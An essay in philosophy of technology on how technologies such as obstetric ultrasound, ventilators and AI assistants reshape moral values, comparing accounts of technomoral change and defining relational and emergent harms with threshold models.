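# How Technologies Reshape Human Values, and the Relational and Emergent Harms That Can Follow

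## The claim that technologies shape human values

Many philosophers of technology hold that a technology can change how people reach their goals and, over time, the goals themselves, because it can change what people regard as good, important or obligatory. The claim matters outside philosophy because people usually judge a new technology, through safety tests, cost-benefit analysis or liability rules, by comparing its effects with a standard they assume will not change.

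Obstetric ultrasound, the routine scan in pregnancy, is a standard example. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) started from Dutch practice at the time, which offered couples two scans. The first, between the 10th and 12th week, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, usually combined with a blood test. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for defects ranging from heart conditions to a cleft lip. Both scans fell within the period when Dutch law allowed abortion under certain conditions, which lasted until the 24th week.

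A fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on an ultrasound screen it looks as big as a newborn and seems to float with no mother around it. Parents can learn its sex, give it a name and put the print in the baby album. Verbeek concluded that the scan presents the fetus as a person, and also as a patient, because the software measures its body for signs of disease. Expectant parents now have to decide whether to have the scan, whether to have further testing, and what to do if it finds something. Declining has also become a decision, which they may have to defend to people who think it irresponsible not to look. Verbeek remarked that even a couple who want only the due date will find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for bad news.

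A scan can make abortion more likely, by revealing a defect in time, or less likely, by strengthening the parents' attachment. Verbeek's claim is about who has to decide, whatever the outcome. The neck-fold measurement gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. Certainty required amniocentesis, an invasive test for which Verbeek gave a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 250, in many cases higher than the risk of Down's syndrome itself. Parents who went ahead accepted, often without thinking of it in those terms, that certainty was worth the risk of losing a healthy fetus.

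Verbeek's evidence is uneven. He drew on earlier research into how women and couples experience the scan, but he cited a single newspaper report for the claim that the 20-week scan had increased abortions for less severe defects. *A routine tool with far-reaching influence*, a study of Australian midwives' views, offers some support. The midwives described an examination that had become normal, that hardly anyone questioned, and that could lead to hard dilemmas and parental anxiety. Two of the study's category labels end in question marks, "A fully informed choice?" and "Reducing societal tolerance for disability?"

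### Instrument, master or mediator

Instrumentalism is the view that a technology is only a means. People choose the ends and deserve any praise or blame. An instrumentalist would say that ultrasound gave parents information, and that parents used the values they already had to decide what to do with it.

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. A determinist would say that once scanners existed, routine screening and selective abortion were bound to follow. Few philosophers defend this view in its pure form, but much early work in the field shares a related picture of technology as a power that stands over human beings and threatens to master them. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger is the usual representative of this picture, though the label fits him badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*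 points out, he saw technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a much older mistake in people's attitude to Being. Later scholars have mostly abandoned the pessimism of this early work.

Technological mediation is the view that a technology helps constitute how people perceive, act and judge, instead of only serving aims they already had. Verbeek argued that instrumentalism overlooks how closely people and their devices develop together, and that determinism, which treats technology as master, separates humans from machines and limits ethics to keeping machines out of the human sphere. The ultrasound case gives some reason to agree with him. Determinism cannot easily explain why the same scanner serves both screening programmes and campaigns against abortion, nor can instrumentalism easily explain why a couple's refusal of the scan now means something. *The Technological Mediation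 of Morality* (2021), an introductory essay by the philosopher John Danaher in Philosophical Disquisitions, presents a moderate form of the position, in which technology is never really neutral but everyone who designs or uses it keeps some influence over its moral significance.

### From perception to moral subjects

The theory of mediation grew out of phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as always directed at something. The American philosopher Don Ihde observed that this directedness mostly passes through devices, and he sorted the ways in which it does so into four relations. Dameski, Spahn and colleagues (2024), in *System-Phenomenology*, give them in the usual notation, where the arrow stands for the direction of a person's attention and the brackets show what belongs together:

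- **Embodiment**, (human – technology) → world. The person perceives through the device and stops noticing it, as with a pair of glasses.
- **Hermeneutic**, human → (technology – world). The person reads the device and learns about the world by interpreting it. A thermometer conveys no sensation of cold, only a number.
- **Alterity**, human → technology (world). The person deals with the device itself as a kind of other, for instance when talking to a chatbot.
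- **Background**, human (technology/world). The device shapes the surroundings while nobody attends to it, like central heating.

The examples of the glasses and the thermometer come from Salas-Guerra (2026), *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts*. Very different objects can share the same kind of relation. Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, lists a telescope, a lady's hat and a blind man's stick together under embodiment. Wellner also argues that AI systems often reverse the relation between person and technology. At a gate with face recognition, the algorithm analyses the traveller's face, and the traveller waits for the result.

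Reading a sonogram is an example of the hermeneutic relation. The scanner translates reflected sound into a picture, which the parents and the doctor have to interpret. They have no original view to compare it with. Ihde's school makes the same point about radio telescopes, which detect radiation that no eye can see, so the translated image is the only way to perceive it.

Ihde's scheme mainly concerns how the world appears to a person, and Verbeek extended it to how the person changes. He argues, roughly, that moral decisions rest on how people perceive and interpret their situation. Technologies help shape those perceptions and interpretations, so they also help determine what counts as a moral problem and whose problem it is. Someone who faces a new problem and answers for it becomes a different moral subject. For example, with prenatal scans, parents who would once have discovered a harelip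 at birth may already have made a decision about it by then.

Verbeek combined this with the late work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated ethics as the work people do to make themselves into a certain kind of person under a certain code. Religions and philosophical systems have long supplied such codes, and Verbeek added that artifacts also impose obligations. On his account, people can still be free, because freedom is a way of relating to the things that shape them. Couples can use the scan only to learn the due date, or accept a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems while refusing amniocentesis. They can also treat every test as an explicit choice, or have no scan at all.

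Verbeek also made the bolder claim that moral agency itself is spread over humans and artifacts. The philosopher Aaron Smith, whom he discusses, held that there is always a human prime mover, however hard to find. The claim that technologies shape values doesn't depend on the bolder one, because a device can change what people care about whether or not it shares in moral agency. It is also hard to think of an observation that would settle the dispute with Smith.

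### Values, norms, preferences and agency

Several things change at once in the ultrasound case, and they are easy to run together.

A value is a lasting standard by which a person or group judges what is good, important or right, such as the conviction that a disabled life is worth as much as any other. A norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which others back with approval or disapproval, such as the idea that responsible parents have the 20-week scan. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as preferring the scan to no scan, and may or may not express a value. Agency is the capacity to form one's own judgment and act on it. Any of these can change without the others. A couple who would rather not have to decide about their child's life may keep all their values and still lose some agency, because they no longer have the option of not deciding.

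A change in behaviour is not enough to show that values have changed. If nearly all couples came to accept the scan, their behaviour would have changed, and perhaps their preferences, but clinics could produce this result by offering the scan to everyone as routine, without changing anyone's values. An increase in abortions for minor defects might mean that parents have become less willing to accept children with such defects, or that parents always had the same wishes and only now have the means to act on them.

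Anaesthesia, an example that Verbeek takes from Gerard de Vries, has the same ambiguity over a longer period. Critics at first condemned it on moral and theological grounds, and today it would be grossly immoral to operate without it. The norm has reversed, but it is less clear whether the underlying value changed. People may have stopped seeing any meaning in pain, or they may always have wanted to spare patients and lacked a way to do it. Likewise, if someone ranks options differently after an hour with a chatbot, their preference has changed, but it takes evidence from a longer period and from different choices to show that their values have changed.

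### The objection that tools are neutral

The popular version of the neutrality objection is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." *On Guns and other Devices*, by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, uses the slogan to illustrate what he says most people believe about technology. Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality thesis explicitly, though Heyndels, in a 2023 article, names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception.

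Pitt argues that artifacts don't have values, because values are what move people to act and an artifact isn't moved to do anything. Designers have aims, but those aims remain their own, and users are free to bring others. If a value were in the object, it should be possible to point to it, yet nobody would find one by taking a scanner apart. Every decision already includes the values of the person making it, so adding a further set of values in the machine would explain nothing.

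The objection is strong in the case of ultrasound. Legislators set the 24-week limit, health authorities decided to offer the scan to everybody, doctors wrote the protocols, and the disapproval came from relatives and neighbours. Without all those people, ultrasound would just be a machine that makes pictures. On this view, talking about what "ultrasound" does to parents hides many human choices, each of which someone could answer for.

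Some replies to the neutrality thesis do not refute it. A 2017 essay published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, observes that the thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for ill effects. That may explain why people believe the thesis, but it is not an argument against it. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* holds that artifacts embody something moral and are open to moral judgment in their own right, which is what Pitt denies. A more careful version of this view is that a list of a scanner's components leaves out what makes it a scanner. Describing it as a scanner requires mentioning its purpose, which people can evaluate.

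Mediation theorists can accept nearly everything Pitt says about objects, because their claim is about what happens to people who live with technology, not about whether values exist inside it. People do choose how to use their tools, but they choose by standards that earlier tools helped shape. Pitt's argument shows where values are located, but not that they stay constant.

The IEET essay says that guns make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. Someone who believes technology is neutral can agree, because tools change what is easy and what is hard, so people with the same values choose differently. This refutes the idea that tools make no moral difference, but it does not show that tools change people's values. Showing that requires empirical evidence, not just conceptual argument.

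### The objection from power

Critics on the political left instead object that mediation theory studies one person with one device and so overlooks who built the device, who profits and who had no say. Longo and Kudina (2026) trace the dispute in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. David Kaplan warned that the approach risks being naive about power, and Feenberg proposed that its formula refer to humans in the plural. Feenberg's theoretical reason, given in *Critical Constructivism*, is that capitalism conditions people's access to power and no inventory of techniques and associations will capture it.

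The case of ultrasound supports the critics to a fair degree. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require a woman to have a scan and view images of the fetus before an abortion. It argues that these laws compel women to become moral spectators and to recognise the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible. The images have the effect that Verbeek described, but the woman views them because the law requires it, and an analysis of only the woman and the images would miss this.

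Verbeek first answered by turning again to Foucault. In a paper whose abstract Foucault News (2013) reproduced, he argued that power is the network of relations in which people become subjects, rather than a threat from outside. He therefore favoured accompanying technology critically and creatively as it develops over resisting it. In *The Struggle for Technology*, a reply to the neo-Marxist philosopher Pieter Lemmens, Verbeek (2015) added that technologies are the medium through which politics takes place, and that broad claims about them lose touch with their subject without close study of particular devices. As evidence, he cited social media's role in protests in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, though he warned against overrating it.

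Verbeek is right to demand close study, but his reply does not adequately answer Feenberg. A critic can agree that a technology's political meaning does not reduce to its origins in a system of production and still insist that those origins matter. A woman subject to a mandatory scan law may also want the law repealed, and learning that power is part of what makes her who she is would not help her much.

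In more recent work, Dameski and colleagues add a middle level to the theory, made up of crowds and groups, between the individual and society. They studied people getting on and off trains, using sensor data and software that identifies groups on the platform. They argue that some patterns recur so often, with different travellers each time, that no account of individuals could explain them. This supports the idea that technologies have effects which exist only at the level of a group, but the study concerns how people move about a platform and offers no direct evidence about values.

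Longo and Kudina dispute the charge of individualism itself. Their example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. These users tend to feel pleasantly recognized at first, then notice that the description is generic or wrong, correct it, and post it online, where strangers compare theirs and joke that the system has told everyone the same thing. Over time, these exchanges produce shared expectations about how people should present themselves. Longo and Kudina therefore consider a private chat political from the start, because it helps form a public standard.

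The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight, consisting largely of blog posts, press articles, a Reddit thread and some first-hand scholarly accounts. People who publish their chatbot portraits are also the people most likely to dispute them. This material leaves out the people a critic of such systems would worry about, who read a flattering description, believe it and never write about it.

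### What the evidence has to settle

The theory therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether technologies change values, through any of the six mechanisms that philosophers have proposed, or mostly change options, habits and norms while values stay the same. The second is whether the resulting harms differ in kind from localised harms, meaning setbacks traceable to one event, at one time, with identifiable victims. Some writers think they differ, because the harms lie in relationships, arise only from many small effects combined, or sustain themselves.

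Ultrasound may provide an example of each kind of harm. A miscarriage after amniocentesis is localised because it happens to a particular family at a particular time and has an identifiable cause. The midwives worry about a more diffuse harm, a decline in tolerance for disability. If a great many couples each made a defensible choice and society became less willing to accept disabled people as a result, disabled people would be harmed, but none of them could trace that harm to a particular scan.

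## How a technology changes moral beliefs and practices

Ultrasound affected the morals of pregnancy by changing couples' choices, other people's expectations and the way parents saw the fetus. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) tried to list all the main ways a technology can affect morals. They define technomoral change as a change in what people believe to be good or right, and in how they act on those beliefs. They take no position on whether moral truth itself can change.

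In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) proposed that a change in behaviour counts as moral change only if it is systematic rather than a passing lapse, it extends across a wide enough population, and people talk about it in moral language and respond to it with emotions such as guilt or pride. These criteria are broad enough that a new norm about answering emails could meet them even if nobody's values had changed.

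### The six mechanisms

A technology can add options. Before mobile phones, people who left the house were out of reach and needed no excuse. Today someone who doesn't answer has chosen not to, and may have to explain why. Danaher and Sætra see this loss of excuses as a common effect of new options, because people have to justify what they could once have said was beyond their control. Technologies also remove options, usually because someone else has gained one. An alcohol interlock keeps a drunk driver from starting the car, and gives courts the option of requiring the device.

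Technologies also change the effort, money, risk or damage to a person's integrity that a decision involves. The usual example is the contraceptive pill, which made sex outside marriage less risky. Anonymous comment sections make it easy to insult a stranger, which weakens the norm of politeness. A girl in a strict religious community could once break a rule among friends, but camera phones make this riskier because someone may film her and share the video. Danaher and Sætra hypothesize that technologies tend to reduce the immediate burdens of a choice while increasing later ones that people are slow to notice, as cars did with air pollution.

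Three of the mechanisms concern relationships. The simplest is that technology makes new relationships possible, with distant people and perhaps with machines. Danaher and Sætra disagree about machines. Danaher has argued that friendship with a robot can have the same kind of value as friendship with a person, while Sætra has argued that love for a robot would be a deficient kind of love, based on power, convenience and control instead of mutuality and respect.

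Technology can change burdens and expectations within existing relationships. Email led people to expect prompt replies, and some countries have since passed laws to limit that expectation. The effect of household technology on women is disputed. On one reading, washing machines and prepared meals freed women's time, which made careers outside the home possible and later expected. On another, people came to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra take no side, because expectations changed on either reading.

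Technology can also shift the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car sales. Customers in a showroom used to be unable to easily compare prices or get out of a negotiation, and salespeople frequently lied to them. Barley found that salespeople bargained more honestly once customers could compare prices on the internet and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone.

The sixth mechanism is that a technology can change how people perceive things, as with ultrasound. A technology can also serve as a model for thinking about other things. Sætra uses "robotomorphy" for the possibility that people who live and work with robots will start to see humans as robot-like and treat any departure from machine-like rationality as a fault to correct.

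These six mechanisms overlap. Danaher and Sætra acknowledge that new expectations within a relationship are a special case of new options and costs, and that every mechanism requires a change in perception, because an option that nobody notices cannot affect anyone's morals.

### How the effects combine

One technology can work through several mechanisms at once. A smartphone lets its owner record a concert, makes it easier to contact distant friends, raises the expectation of a reply, and may lead its owner to see an evening out as material to post. Technologies can also counteract each other, as cars and interlocks do, or reinforce each other, as the internet, camera phones and machine learning do in making privacy harder to protect. The effects on individuals and society can differ. A robot companion might relieve one person's loneliness, but if millions of people had one, a government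 might be forced to rethink family policy.

Second-order effects are changes that follow from earlier moral changes, often in a different area of life. Danaher and Sætra illustrate them with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup, which steadied a mounted warrior enough for horse and rider to fight as a single unit. The first-order effect was to give commanders a new option so effective that ignoring it would have been a failure of duty. The second-order effects arose because knights needed land and food, and the feudal system that supplied these brought its own norms of hierarchy, property and honour. White's thesis is controversial, and critics argue that he overstated the stirrup's role. Each step in such a chain needs its own evidence, because a commander's reasons for using cavalry do not show where ideas of chivalry came from.

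### An assistant that people consult before their friends

An AI assistant that will discuss almost any subject could in principle involve all six mechanisms. Suppose that Maria quarrels with her sister and tells an assistant about it before she tells any of her friends, and that many other people get into the same habit.

The assistant gives Maria the new option of asking for advice at three in the morning. It also makes asking easier, since she doesn't have to wait, owe anyone a favour or admit to a friend that she behaved badly. This much describes what the product offers, but any further effects are conjecture. She might talk to her friends less, or she might use the assistant to prepare for a conversation with one of them.

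If Maria did talk to her friends less, she might come to treat the assistant as a confidant, forming a new relationship. Danaher's view of robots allows that this relationship could be valuable, while on Sætra's view it would lack mutuality. Her friends' expectations might then change. A friend who gets a long, confused account of the quarrel might wonder why Maria hadn't sorted it out with the assistant first. Power might also shift. Maria could use the assistant to check a domineering friend's advice, and the company that runs it would gain some influence over many family quarrels. Finally, Maria's perception might change, so that she saw the quarrel as a problem with a solution and her friends' rambling, partial advice as a poor version of the assistant's.

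Friends who hear fewer confidences may also offer fewer of their own, even if they never use an assistant. But each of these steps could go the other way. If people took routine worries to an assistant, their friends might value being asked for advice more than they do now.

Even if every step happened as described, people's values might not have changed. They might still believe that good friends confide in each other, and regret how seldom they do it. Their values would have changed only if they no longer saw confiding as part of a good friendship, and judged their own and other people's friendships accordingly.

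### When existing values fail to handle a problem

The six mechanisms are ways a technology can alter people's circumstances, but they don't explain why altered circumstances only sometimes change a value. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) offers an explanation that draws on the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. It defines values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences" and that a society shares to some extent. People use them to work out what is at stake in a situation and to judge it, but existing values can turn out to be unsuited to a new situation.

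Dewey used the word "value" for three things. Immediate value is a person's unreflective reaction to a situation, such as pleasure or unease. Value as the result of inquiry is a considered judgment about what is desirable in that situation, together with the action that carries it out. A generalised value is an abstract idea, such as privacy or justice, that people bring from earlier cases to new ones. Van de Poel and Kudina reserve the word for generalised values and explain value change by how all three interact.

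In their account, change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They first have to turn this unease into a definite problem. They then try out existing values as hypotheses, reinterpret them to fit the case, act on the result, and see whether the unease goes away. If it doesn't, they try again.

Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera that appeared in 2013, led people to think differently about privacy. Google promised wearers control over their own data, following the familiar idea that privacy means control over information. But people near a wearer could not tell whether the glasses were filming them, in a cinema, on a date or in a gym locker room. They objected before they could clearly explain what was wrong. In time they developed other ideas of privacy, for instance that strangers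 in public should politely leave each other alone.

Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three possible outcomes. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one case only. In value adaptation, the new interpretation carries over to other cases. This happened with the "right to be forgotten", which European law recognised in 2014 after old photographs and convictions had remained easy to find online for years. In value emergence, a new value forms because existing ones are no help. Their example is sustainability, which became a widely shared value in the late 20th century.

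The examples don't fit the categories very well. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the right to be forgotten could count as any of the three, partly because a British law of 1974 already allowed some offenders to put old convictions behind them. They also trace worries about the exhaustion of the earth to Plato, and the term sustainability to German forestry in 1713. Whether sustainability is a new value or an old one with a wider scope depends on how finely one divides values, and the theory has no rule for this. Researchers have proposed simulating the account on computers, partly to make such assumptions explicit.

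On the pragmatist account, if Maria feels better after talking to the assistant and none of her friends mind, no one has a reason to start an inquiry, and her idea of friendship should stay as it was. For it to change, someone would have to be uncomfortable, such as a friend who is hurt to be the last to hear about the quarrel.

### New concepts: brain death and reproductive autonomy

Conceptual mediation is the idea that a technology can change morality by changing the concepts people use to classify a situation. It is the subject of a 2025 reply to Danaher and Sætra. The clearest case is brain death, which Danaher and Sætra used as an example of added options, because the mechanical ventilator made it possible to keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. The history reconstructed in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) suggests that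 this new option was only the first part of the change.

Ventilators came into use in the early 1950s. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom doctors "had no language". Two years later anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he left it to doctors to define death. One American newspaper took his statement to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, while another took it to mean that they could withdraw treatment. Meanwhile, surgeons had begun to transplant organs. Participants at a 1966 symposium could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so only for the sake of transplants.

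In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* lists the pressures behind the proposal, including rising medical costs, doubts about treatment that did patients no good, and the prospect of heart transplants. Under the old criterion, a doctor who removed the heart of a patient in an irreversible coma risked breaking homicide law.

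The norm that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead stayed the same, but who counted as dead changed, and with it what surgeons were allowed to do. The ventilator had provided the option years earlier, but that did not settle whether anyone should use it. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes the years in between as a period of "normative disorientation". The patients were dead by the standard of brain activity and unaided breathing but alive by the standard of heart function, so clinicians and relatives could no longer use the distinction between living and dead to decide what to do.

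Danaher and Sætra could reply that their sixth mechanism, perception, already covers this, since it includes new mental models and the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, did supply new information. But doctors disagreed about what a flat EEG meant, and a patient on a ventilator still had a beating heart and a chest that rose and fell. The new concept of death required relatives to accept that someone who looked alive was dead. That is a good reason to treat a change of concepts as a separate mechanism, though the case for crediting the technology is weaker because a committee wrote the definition, and critics have said the committee was too concerned with the supply of organs.

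Reproductive autonomy, the idea that a woman has the authority to decide whether and when to have children, is a less clear example. Nickel and colleagues connect it with both the pill and the home pregnancy test, which came on the market in the late 1970s. Until then a doctor had to confirm a pregnancy, and in 1976 one practitioner called the kits "potentially dangerous" and asked for legislation to limit them. With a home test, a woman could find out alone, and many decided what to do about the pregnancy before telling anyone. Women who bought the test still risked gossip, so some travelled to another town to get one. Over time, the public came to see these women as responsible for their own bodies rather than promiscuous.

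Nickel and colleagues say this last change came with the success of the movement for reproductive rights, so it's hard to tell how much the test itself contributed. Some of their evidence is also irrelevant. For example, they quote a husband who recalled sniffing the test because he didn't know what it was. He was puzzled by an unfamiliar object rather than unsure what was right.

### Moral uncertainty and uneven change

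Nickel and colleagues used these cases to improve on an earlier theory by Tsjalling Swierstra and others. In that theory, people follow moral routines without thinking about them until a technology disrupts those routines, which leads to public debate and eventually to new routines. Nickel and colleagues objected that routines can change quietly, that a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it, and that new routines can appear without replacing old ones. They argued that a change is disruptive when it creates moral uncertainty, meaning that people don't know which values or concepts apply to their situation. People find this uncertainty distressing because they may wrong someone without knowing it.

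In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) asks whether the moral uncertainty caused by disruptive innovation is itself a harm. One answer is that it always is, because it keeps people from knowing what they owe each other. A more qualified answer makes exceptions when the innovation proves to be for the best or the uncertainty comes from deliberating well.

Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, extended this work to differences between people. He criticised the "Simple Change Model", in which nearly everybody in a society replaces one set of values with another. He argued that this does happen, but that there are at least two other patterns. In emergent change, people acquire values for a new setting without giving up their existing ones. Nickel's example is a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who picks up values such as open access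 from life online. These values may later conflict with those of people outside that setting. In differential change, groups move in different directions, as when social media users with moderately different views become more extreme. Another example is the arrival of the pill among Black Americans, some of whom had reason to associate birth control with forced sterilisation.

Nickel also opposed the Bypass Model, which attributes value change to outside forces and ignores what individuals experience. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has argued in its favour. He grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed many racist and homophobic attitudes, but he can't remember giving them up, so he looks for the explanation mainly in social structure. Nickel responded by citing an anthropologist who, between 2009 and 2015, observed women in Jordan who were unsure which rules of courtship and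 marriage still applied. He added that uncertainty can explain why some societies reach a stalemate over a new technology or settle on an arbitrary rule.

Neither reply is decisive. The Jordanian women show that some people do feel the change, but Pleasants changed his attitudes without noticing, and his case needs explaining too. Stalemates can also arise when interest groups clash and each is certain of its position. Nickel himself says his categories still have to be tested against historical cases.

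### What would count against each account

| Account | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Six mechanisms (Danaher and Sætra) | Moral change follows a change in options, costs, relationships or perception | Very little, since the list is open-ended and most entries allow opposite results |
| Pragmatism (van de Poel and Kudina) | People feel uneasy, find that their existing values don't help, and revise them | A lasting change of values with no unease beforehand |
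| Conceptual mediation | Practice changes when people reclassify a case, even if the norm stays the same | A practice that had already changed before the new concept appeared |
| Pluralistic model (Nickel) | Groups change in different ways, and people whose old values are displaced often feel uncertain | Evidence that individual experience adds nothing to an explanation by outside forces |

Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy of six mechanisms mostly classifies moral changes. They say they defend no particular thesis, and a full explanation would have to specify which way morals will move and under what conditions. For example, they write that if fake videos make the truth harder to find, people may settle for reassurance or may come to value truth more. Either result would fit the mechanism. Some entries do make testable predictions. Barley found that salespeople became more honest once customers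 could compare prices. The result could have been different, and other researchers could look for the same effect in other trades.

The pragmatist account makes a riskier claim and so explains more, provided that researchers can measure unease separately from the change it is supposed to cause. Otherwise they can always find some discomfort in the record once they know that a value has changed. Nickel and colleagues come close to this problem when they write that disrupted moral behaviour always involves a moment of uncertainty. But they also suggest that social media may be an exception, because it may disrupt morality by dividing people into groups that no longer inquire together, so that the uncertainty never arises.

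AI assistants may be another exception, because they are convenient and pleasant to use. If a study followed users for several years and found that their standards for friendship had changed without any of them ever feeling uneasy, the pragmatist account would be wrong about assistants. Pleasants's experience of changing his attitudes without noticing would be the better guide.

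## What makes a harm relational, emergent or recursive

If Maria and everyone she knows gradually stopped expecting friends to confide in each other, and none of them minded, it would be hard to say who had been harmed. Part of the difficulty is the word "harm", which most writers on the harms of algorithms never define, according to Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark's *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024). Those who do define it usually follow the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to an interest. A person has an interest in something if how it fares makes them better or worse off. Feinberg's account is comparative, so an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

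### Victim, baseline and cause

Applying this account requires identifying a victim, a baseline and a cause. When amniocentesis causes a miscarriage, the victims are the parents, the baseline is the pregnancy continuing, and the cause is the needle. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) observes that people in the West tend to picture every harm this way, as something that one action does to one individual at one moment. Maria's case doesn't fit this picture because she is content, nobody knows what her friendships would have been like without assistants, and the cause is thousands of separate chats by many people.

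The account has trouble with simpler cases too. People can have a stake in almost anything, reasonable or not. They can also adapt so well to a bad situation that they don't notice a setback that would be obvious to an outsider. If a man breaks his leg on the way to the airport and so misses a flight that crashes, he counts as unharmed under the comparison, because he would otherwise have died. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem.

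Feinberg distinguished harms from wrongs, which are unjust ways of treating someone. A justified layoff may harm an employee without wronging her, and a correctly calculated dose of radiation may do the same to a cancer patient. Diberardino and colleagues found that even writers who cite Feinberg often merge the two and define a harm as a wrongful setback. That definition would rule out harm in Maria's case too quickly. Nobody in her circle has done anything wrong, so nothing that happened to their friendships could count as a harm.

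Feinberg also held that an unpleasant experience is harmful only if it interferes with an interest. A friend who feels a pang at being the last to hear about the quarrel has not yet been harmed in his sense, but she has been if the friendship then gets worse.

### Relational harm

A relational harm is damage to a relationship, or to the conditions for good relationships. A harm is relational if we would miss it by describing how each person is doing separately, without mentioning how they relate to one another. For example, Maria may be sleeping well and her friend may have a busy social life, yet they may no longer trust each other.

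In an essay for a London School of Economics blog, Jun-E Tan pictured society as a network of dots joined by lines. An individual harm affects one dot and a collective harm affects many, but a societal harm affects the lines, including those between people whom no AI system has harmed directly. Tan's example is political advertising about climate change in Europe, which reached young people much more than older ones. Age groups with such different information could plausibly become more hostile to each other, but the research Tan cites was about who saw the advertisements, and Tan says only that they "presumably" affect social ties.

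Some philosophers go further and hold that relationships make people who they are. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) describe a relational self that is always being formed through its dealings with other people and its surroundings. On this view, people's interests come from their relationships instead of preceding them. Schiller and colleagues add that this explains how individuality is possible. They are interested in AI assistants that draft a person's replies and make their reservations. Unlike a human secretary, who has their own standpoint, such an assistant works only from within the user's. The paper offers a framework for thinking about the effects of these assistants without predicting what they will be.

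Believing in relational harm does not require believing in the relational self. Someone who thinks of people as self-contained can still grant that Maria and her friend each have an interest in their friendship, so both are victims on Feinberg's account if it withers. The relational self makes a difference only if the friendship withers and both women are content. If people's preferences come from their relationships, the loss may itself have produced this contentment. But a critic could dismiss anyone's satisfaction with any change in the same way. To tell a loss from a mere change, the critic needs a baseline, and has to decide whether to take it from the old values or the new ones.

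*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three relational harms that emotionally responsive AI systems may cause. The first is parasocial attachment, in which a user invests feelings in a system that has nothing at stake. The second is the displacement of human relationships and the decline of the abilities they require. Friends misunderstand each other and have to make up, and someone used to an AI that never causes friction may find this harder to bear. The last is harm to third parties, the people in a user's life who get less of the user's attention or patience.

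Only some of this is relational by the test above. If Maria became attached to an assistant and suffered for it, a description of Maria alone would include the harm. Ifländer and colleagues also claim that no framework based on individuals can capture the harms to third parties. That claim is too strong, because a friend who loses a confidante is an individual whose interests have been set back. The friend's position is unusual because she has never used the system, cannot see the conversations, and didn't agree to anything.

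### Emergent harm

A harm is emergent if it appears across a group or over a long period but not in any single interaction, so a safety reviewer who reads one conversation at a time would miss it. Ifländer and colleagues give the case of a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. They argue that no single recommendation caused the harm. Some of those items may well have been harmful by themselves, but the case does show that a harm can build up over time in one identifiable person.

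For groups, the clearest demonstration comes from the American sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Granovetter studied choices that become more attractive as more people make them, such as joining a riot, going on strike or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others who have to act before that person will. Suppose the choice is whether to take one's troubles to an assistant before telling any friends, and 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have adopted the practice.

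If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still starts, but nobody else will join after only one example, so the practice stops with one adopter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first riot as the work of a radical crowd and the second as the work of one troublemaker among solid citizens, though the crowds are almost identical.

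In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has adopted the practice at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. The people who will have adopted it one step later are those whose thresholds the present level satisfies:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. In the original group this happens after everyone has joined, and in the altered group it happens after only one person has.

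Granovetter took people's preferences as given and kept their thresholds fixed, so the practice spreads without any change of values. A practice can also fail to spread even when everybody wants it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. Each would join if one other person did, so they all wait. Friends who had stopped confiding in each other could be stuck in the same way, each wishing somebody would start again.

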